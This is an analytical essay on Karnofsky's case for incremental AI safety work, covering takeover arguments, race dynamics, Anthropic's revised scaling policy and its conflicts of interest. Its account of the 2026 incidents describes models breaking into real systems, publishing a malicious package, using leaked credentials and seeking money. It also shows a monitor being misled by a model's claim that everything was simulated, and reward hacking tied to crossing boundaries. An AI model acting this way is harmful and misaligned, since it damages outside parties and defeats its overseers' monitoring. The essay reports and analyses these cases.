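Yudkowsky and Soares made the wider case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that because developers train AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, the systems end up with goals that nobody chose. Similarly, evolution shaped humans to reproduce, but they invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with its own goals would have no reason to leave people the resources they need to live. MIRI's essay *The Problem* calls on governments to halt development.

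Karnofsky uses evolution to argue the other way. He says natural selection was close to the training process most likely to produce power-seeking. Each person had about 80 years to pursue one goal by any means, with no penalty for unwanted behaviour along the way, and humans ended up fairly power-seeking, though not completely. Training an AI to write programs on request seems very different to him, more like a whole career as a software engineer. That might teach someone to cheat occasionally and play office politics, but it probably wouldn't make them want to become a dictator.

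The argument seems to me reasonable for human-level systems and weak for anything much smarter, which Karnofsky more or less admits. Soares has described a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly become general and its alignment fails to keep up. Good behaviour at human level would then be little evidence of good behaviour afterwards. Karnofsky's scenario is still possible, since it only requires the earlier systems to do useful work, but they would have to prepare for a kind of mind that nobody had been able to test.

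In Karnofsky's own story of an AI takeover, the AI first behaves well enough to win people's trust. A lack of visible power-seeking is therefore only modest evidence that an AI isn't seeking power.

### The 2026 incidents

Much better evidence about what models do when they go wrong came in the summer of 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet.

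In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it asserted that none of this was real, despite considerable evidence that it was. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that it was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack.

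Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other AI systems or tried to evade oversight. On its face this supports Karnofsky, because the models were misaligned and did real harm but were not trying to gain power for themselves.

Still, the distinction looks less reassuring now. In 2025 Karnofsky had said that nobody was seeing models try to put money in their own bank accounts. But Mythos 5 did look for money, trying to use payment credentials and searching for cryptocurrency, because it needed a phone number to register an email address. It sought the money to complete the task it had been given. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the trouble to begin this way, with an AI taking resources because they are useful for something else. A model with a larger task and fewer obstacles could do a lot of damage without seeking power for its own sake.

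There is also some evidence that learning to cheat on small tasks can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. Karnofsky had hoped that a model that learned to fake success on a program would not learn much else from it, though he said nobody knew. Anthropic tested nine models in a simplified simulation of another attack. Eight never carried out the attack, but the ninth, which researchers had trained to be more willing to reward hack, carried it out in 38% of runs. Anthropic suspects reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in their willingness to cross boundaries, but has not confirmed this.

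The evidence for Karnofsky's confidence in simple precautions is mixed. In "Less Dignity, More Hope" he imagined himself as an AI watched by three other AIs while someone probed his brain, and concluded that a takeover attempt would feel hopeless. But one of Anthropic's existing monitors, itself an AI model, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's explanation that everything was simulated. When researchers hid the explanation, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

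Anthropic also had a fairly easy fix available. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish. The version it released, which employees found much more usable, was trained without those tasks. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This would give Karnofsky a good example of people handling AI badly despite having a fix available, although nobody knows how well such a fix would work in much more capable systems.

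Anthropic was investigating its own models. In July it said the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the simulation, but in September it withdrew that claim as too strong. METR has agreed to investigate independently. The assessment also leaves out a separate incident from testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

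### When the careful side has most of the resources

Karnofsky's case for partial safety also depends on how much of the world's AI is well behaved. If the three leading companies take decent precautions, a group behind them takes fewer, and some stragglers take none, most of the world's AI would be fairly well behaved and would help detect and stop the rest. He told Wiblin that if the good side has 90% of the resources, or even 70%, it will probably win. Similarly, most countries have a working legal system even though criminals have fewer scruples than the police.

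Wiblin's strongest counter-example was biological weapons, where a small group might do enormous damage however many resources everyone else has. Someone seeking help with an attack can also look for the AI model with the weakest safeguards. Karnofsky accepted biology as a possible exception, but said that no biological weapon had ever had that effect and that small groups have rarely done such damage in history.

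Wiblin also asked what happens if the most reckless company is ahead, since it could reach an explosion first and gain a lead that nobody can close. Governments might make this more likely by handing military power to AI before they are comfortable doing so, because they fear that a rival will. Karnofsky replied that a careful company might get there first, in which case a reckless one would arrive late and with fewer resources. If careful companies are not ahead, he said, "then we do have a problem".

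That is a large condition, and recklessness may itself help a company get ahead. The argument also assumes that the careful companies' AI is on the good side. Karnofsky says that if almost all AI systems were trying to take over, even for different reasons, humanity would be in serious trouble. Companies train their models in similar ways, so the models could easily share a fault, and Anthropic notes that other companies also disclosed security incidents in 2026. Having 90% of the resources helps the careful companies much less if all their models have the same fault.

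### The logistic curve

Yudkowsky's pessimism suggests a different reason to doubt that small improvements matter. The chance of success may follow an S-shaped curve as the amount of good work increases, nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The usual formula for this logistic curve is p = 1/(1 + e^−x), where p is the chance of success and x stands for how favourable the situation is.

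In an example with invented positions, one unit of effort far below the threshold moves x from −5 to −4 and raises the chance of success from 0.7% to 1.8%. Near the threshold, the same effort moves x from −1 to 0 and raises the chance from 27% to 50%, a gain about twenty times as large. Yudkowsky measures "dignity" in log odds, which is what x is in this formula, so both efforts earn the same credit.

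Karnofsky says he has tried hard to understand why anyone would be confident of being far down the curve, and has failed. He thinks the underlying idea is that an AI will ruthlessly optimise the world for something, so either its goal is exactly right or everyone dies. If AI systems can instead have a muddle of drives, as people do, many intermediate outcomes are possible. Whether there is a sharp threshold therefore depends heavily on the earlier dispute about motives.

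Uncertainty about the answer favours Karnofsky. Someone who thinks the two positions in the illustration are equally likely should expect a unit of effort to add about 12 percentage points, nearly all of it from the possibility that the threshold is close. A person would have to be almost sure that humanity is far down the curve to dismiss modest safety work on these grounds. The incidents of 2026 are bad news about alignment, but they don't justify that much certainty.

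## The case for working at a frontier AI company, and the case against

Karnofsky thinks a frontier AI company is unusually well placed to do this modest safety work. But such a company also helps drive the race, and many people who fear AI think working for one is wrong however much safety research it does. His answer rests on his view of who actually wants to slow down.

### Whether the race is a coordination problem

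The first table below shows the race as a prisoner's dilemma, the usual view among people worried about AGI. Each company ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking listed first. The numbers in both tables are illustrative because Karnofsky gave none.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Company A does better by racing whatever company B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get a payoff of 2 each, though they would get 3 each if neither raced. They have good reason to make a deal, and a company that races without trying to make one contributes to the worse outcome.

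Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that this explains almost nothing about AI. He thinks the rival would rather everyone race than everyone slow down.

| | Eager company slows | Eager company races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company slows | 3, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Careful company races | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |

Both companies still race, but now no agreement to slow down would suit them both. If both slowed down, the careful company's payoff would rise from 2 to 3 and the eager one's would fall from 3 to 2, so the eager one would refuse. If the careful company slows down alone, the eager one gets its favourite outcome. A more high-minded careful company might like mutual slowing best of all, but the eager company would race anyway. Karnofsky compares the situation to being in the wilderness with tigers that want to kill you, where fighting back isn't defecting.

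Karnofsky accepts that, with littering, you should act as you would want like-minded people to act. He says this rule doesn't help with the AI race, because his decision to leave it has almost no correlation with what rival companies decide.

Wiblin suggested that the prisoner's dilemma might have been real around 2019 to 2021, when a few companies led the field and their leaders were anxious about AGI. Karnofsky partly agreed. He said a withdrawal by people like him ten years ago would have slowed progress much more than one now, though still only moderately. But the delay would have been less useful, because nobody was doing much with the time. He later conceded that if all the leading companies had responsible scaling policies and each went ahead only because the others might, that "should be a solvable problem", though a couple of companies that don't care would be enough to prevent a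 solution.

So the argument depends on how many eager companies there are and how close they are to the front. Karnofsky says he is fairly well placed to know what the big players say in private and would be astonished if Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg secretly wanted to slow down, though outsiders can't check this.

The public evidence from 2026 is mixed. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI also scrapped a model, Astra 6.1. Then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, addressed the UN Security Council. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also spoke there. In an October essay for the newsletter Transformer,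 "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (2026), he described their speeches as very similar to his own call to slow down.

OpenAI, at least, will pause when its own systems alarm it, which counts against the simplest version of Karnofsky's view. But an eleven-day pause does little harm to a company's competitive position, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI would accept one lasting months. Bengio doubts that the chief executives mean what they say, because their companies have kept pushing towards AI that improves itself.

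### Three routes and the safety tax

Karnofsky's favourite way for a frontier company to help is to take a promising safety measure, find its flaws, and make it cheap enough for competitors to copy, as food companies copied one another's cage-free pledges. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and has spread throughout the industry. Some people say it spread because it makes AI more useful and that it has little to do with safety, and Karnofsky did not try to settle that. A newer example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make its models harder to jailbreak.

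The second route is competition for staff, which may lead rivals to invent precautions that Anthropic has not thought of. The third is informing the world about how powerful models behave. Anthropic has a system called Clio for studying how people use its models while protecting users' privacy. Exporting safety measures works only if competitors adopt them. Karnofsky accepted that if Anthropic alone took precautions, Wiblin would be largely right that the most reckless company could decide the outcome.

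All of this takes money and staff and slows a company down, a burden people in the field call the safety tax. Wiblin asked how a company could bear it and still have the best models. Karnofsky answered that many of Anthropic's best people joined because they wanted to take on that burden, which partly offsets it. He also said a company can keep the tax low by doing the hard work at the start, just as subsidised research made solar power able to compete with coal on its merits.

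Karnofsky added that Anthropic might not remain both competitive and careful. Wiblin suggested that fiercer competition could eventually absorb nearly all the company's resources, and Karnofsky called that "a very strong possibility".

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, thinks competition already has too much influence. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that it pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's worst partly through luck. Karnofsky could be right that safety often takes few resources, and Benton could be right that companies still invest too little in it. But departures like Benton's weaken the talent argument, which depends on safety-minded people wanting to be at Anthropic.

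Wiblin also wondered whether the next talented, safety-minded person should instead join the most reckless company they could tolerate, where nobody else might push for even the easiest precautions. Karnofsky's rule of thumb is that eight or nine in ten such people should join the most responsible company they can think of, and one or two should do the opposite. One reason is that people work better among colleagues who share their aims. Another is that if the best safety researchers flocked to the worst companies, being responsible would make it harder for a company to hire. His impression is that people who chose a company because they thought it needed them more have tended to be disappointed.

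Karnofsky also said that when safety staff leave a company, it tends to move researchers from capabilities work to replace them. A safety researcher who joins may therefore just free somebody else to make the models more powerful. He raised this as a reason to avoid less responsible companies, but it applies to Anthropic too, which weakens his own case.

The rule is for people choosing among AI companies, and Karnofsky doesn't think everyone in the field should work at Anthropic. He said his own case was unusual because the main thing a nonprofit can offer is neutrality, and nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked, since he is married to Anthropic's president.

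### What became of the promise to pause

Karnofsky told Wiblin that responsible scaling policies had produced both good and bad results. After Anthropic adopted its policy, the security team said it could not comply without more people, and got them. The policy also pushed the company to build its jailbreak protections, which involved many teams with other priorities. Most of the AI regulation that had passed or looked likely to pass borrowed heavily from these policies.

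However, Karnofsky thought some of the companies' commitments were unreasonable. Some companies had promised to protect model weights from a lone terrorist, but anyone able to steal a model, retrain it and run it probably has an easier way to do harm. The bigger problem was that so many people read the policies as promises to pause alone that any revision looked like a betrayal. He wanted to remove that implied promise. If Anthropic paused while competitors went ahead with equally dangerous models, he said, it would give up its place at the frontier and barely reduce the risk.

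When Wiblin asked for questions on Twitter, the most popular by a wide margin was what level of capability would make Anthropic stop. Karnofsky, answering only for himself, said he would not use a capability threshold. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, but would continue with an AI of any capability if there was a strong enough case that it was not trying to take over. If an AI might be able to take over and might want to, he would consider what a pause could achieve. It might persuade governments to regulate, or just make people laugh at the "crazy safety doomers".

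In February 2026, seven months after the recording, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the implied promise to pause on its own. Anthropic now presents what it would take to make AI safe as recommendations for the whole industry. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it thinks it can meet itself, and risk reports on its models. If it goes ahead with a high-risk system, it has to explain how its protections compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Karnofsky's boss, Jared Kaplan, telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

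Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he explained that people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach that level within two years. He saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing, possibly for years. The policy was also distorting the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

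He had also come to believe that being unable to show a model is safe is far from being able to show it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping with certain weapons was low. More than nine months later, despite considerable effort, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that pauses in this gap will seem to be raising a false alarm. He can imagine circumstances in which a company would be right to pause alone, and has described some in a private document, but he does not trust anyone to turn them into a rule in advance.

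Karnofsky denies that the race is a coordination problem, which sets him apart from Anthropic's official reasoning. GovAI describes the company's main justification as a collective action problem, in which a developer that slows down alone falls behind. Racing is the best response in both tables above, so either view can justify dropping the promise. But a company that believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma should be working hard for an agreement, and Karnofsky says the new policy's commitments about competitors are meant more to signal intentions than to solve a coordination problem.

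Critics in the comments on his post said Anthropic had broken its word. One wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions on that basis. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Commenters also quoted an earlier piece in which he said companies would delay development if necessary. He pointed out that he had suggested an escape clause like METR's in the same piece.

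The critic who had heard the promises from employees thought Karnofsky himself had been clear and consistent. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the commitments. So Karnofsky seems to have kept his own word. But people had good reason to believe that Anthropic had promised more, and he accepts that the company is responsible for that impression.

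### The conflict of interest

Wiblin said Karnofsky and his wife had a stake in Anthropic worth tens of millions of dollars, conceivably hundreds. Karnofsky called concern about this "totally legitimate". He said that he had never cared much about money and that the company's success would not change how he lived, but that he did not expect anyone to believe this. He said listeners should not trust him but should instead consider whether his arguments make sense, what he might know that they don't, and what might be distorting his views.

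Karnofsky had once been keen on unusual governance structures, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is gradually gaining the power to appoint most of the board. By 2025 he was less enthusiastic and saw the trust as an experiment. He would judge a company on everything it has done, compared with its competitors. In his view, anyone who can't do that doesn't have to trust any AI company.

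Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press reported that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, so Wiblin's estimate is probably far too low now. Months earlier, a commenter on Karnofsky's post about the new policy had predicted that going public would make him a billionaire by marriage, and was astonished that people were writing "walls of text" about the policy without mentioning the money.

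Readers can check some of Karnofsky's arguments for themselves, as he advises. They can judge whether an eager rival would refuse a deal, but they cannot verify what he has heard rivals say in private. His role in the new policy is more awkward, because he led the rewriting of a rule that might have forced Anthropic to stop, when stopping could have cost his family a fortune. His reasons may be good, but the decision to stop now depends more on the judgement of people who would lose money if the company stopped. Outside reviewers could help, and Anthropic was already arranging a review of its first risk report, but the policy does not require one until the company's models reach a very high level of capability.

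### Joining, leaving and changing the rules

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied to a long post that accused Anthropic's leaders of breaking or quietly weakening safety commitments. The commenter wrote that much of what the post described felt "shady" and undercut the justifications for Anthropic that Karnofsky had given on the podcast and Joe Carlsmith in a blog post.

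Carlsmith, the philosopher whose distinction between misaligned and power-seeking AI Karnofsky relies on, announced his own move to Anthropic in November 2025, days after the episode came out. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says that he would help design Claude's character and the written account of how it should behave. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about power-seeking and scheming AI, so he knew the case for alarm well. Karnofsky had listed this job among the ways a frontier company can reduce risk.

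Other people were leaving the industry by the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit in September and accused both companies of "playing with our lives", according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Coxon told Time that colleagues had become almost resigned to the race and were just trying to make their own part of it as safe as possible, an unflattering description of the approach Karnofsky recommends.

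In his essay, Bengio quoted Coxon and asked people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He accepted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought that their safety work was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He rejected the argument that each company must win the race because only it will behave morally. Bengio has an interest here too, though not a commercial one. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and it needs staff. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, so researchers who leave have somewhere to go. Karnofsky warned that it would do harm on balance if everyone who shares his fears left, but a few departures might do little harm.

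Amodei defended the opposite strategy that month in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that Anthropic raises the standard for everyone by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and that this works far better from the frontier. He calls this strategy a "race to the top". He listed decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin listed actions that looked to him more like racing, including $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on speeding up AI research, which Amodei considered ordinary business.

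CA23, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, thinks Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause to spend its lead on alignment, and then gamble on a single decisive act with what it builds next. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls this plan deeply flawed but lists six points in its favour. Two support Karnofsky fairly directly: Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. CA23 also thinks that Anthropic's models are obviously better aligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's, and that hardly anyone else has a complete plan. One of CA23's objections is that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month, which would badly damage a plan that depends on pausing while ahead. A short lead matters less for spreading precautions that are easy to adopt, because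 Anthropic only needs to stay close enough for others to copy it.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than your competitors. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. Karnofsky's description of the race lends weight to this argument. A company eager to race will not agree to slow down out of self-interest, so someone has to change its incentives, most obviously through a law that binds everyone.

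Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. Amodei says it played a key part in passing SB 53, a California AI law, and argued for a stronger version. But in 2026 it circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden a good deal of state law and made it very hard for the government to block an AI system. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better. When Wiblin asked in 2025 whether Anthropic was pushing hard enough for strong regulation, Karnofsky mostly declined to answer. He said that he was not on the policy team and that asking for a law does not reliably make it more likely to pass.
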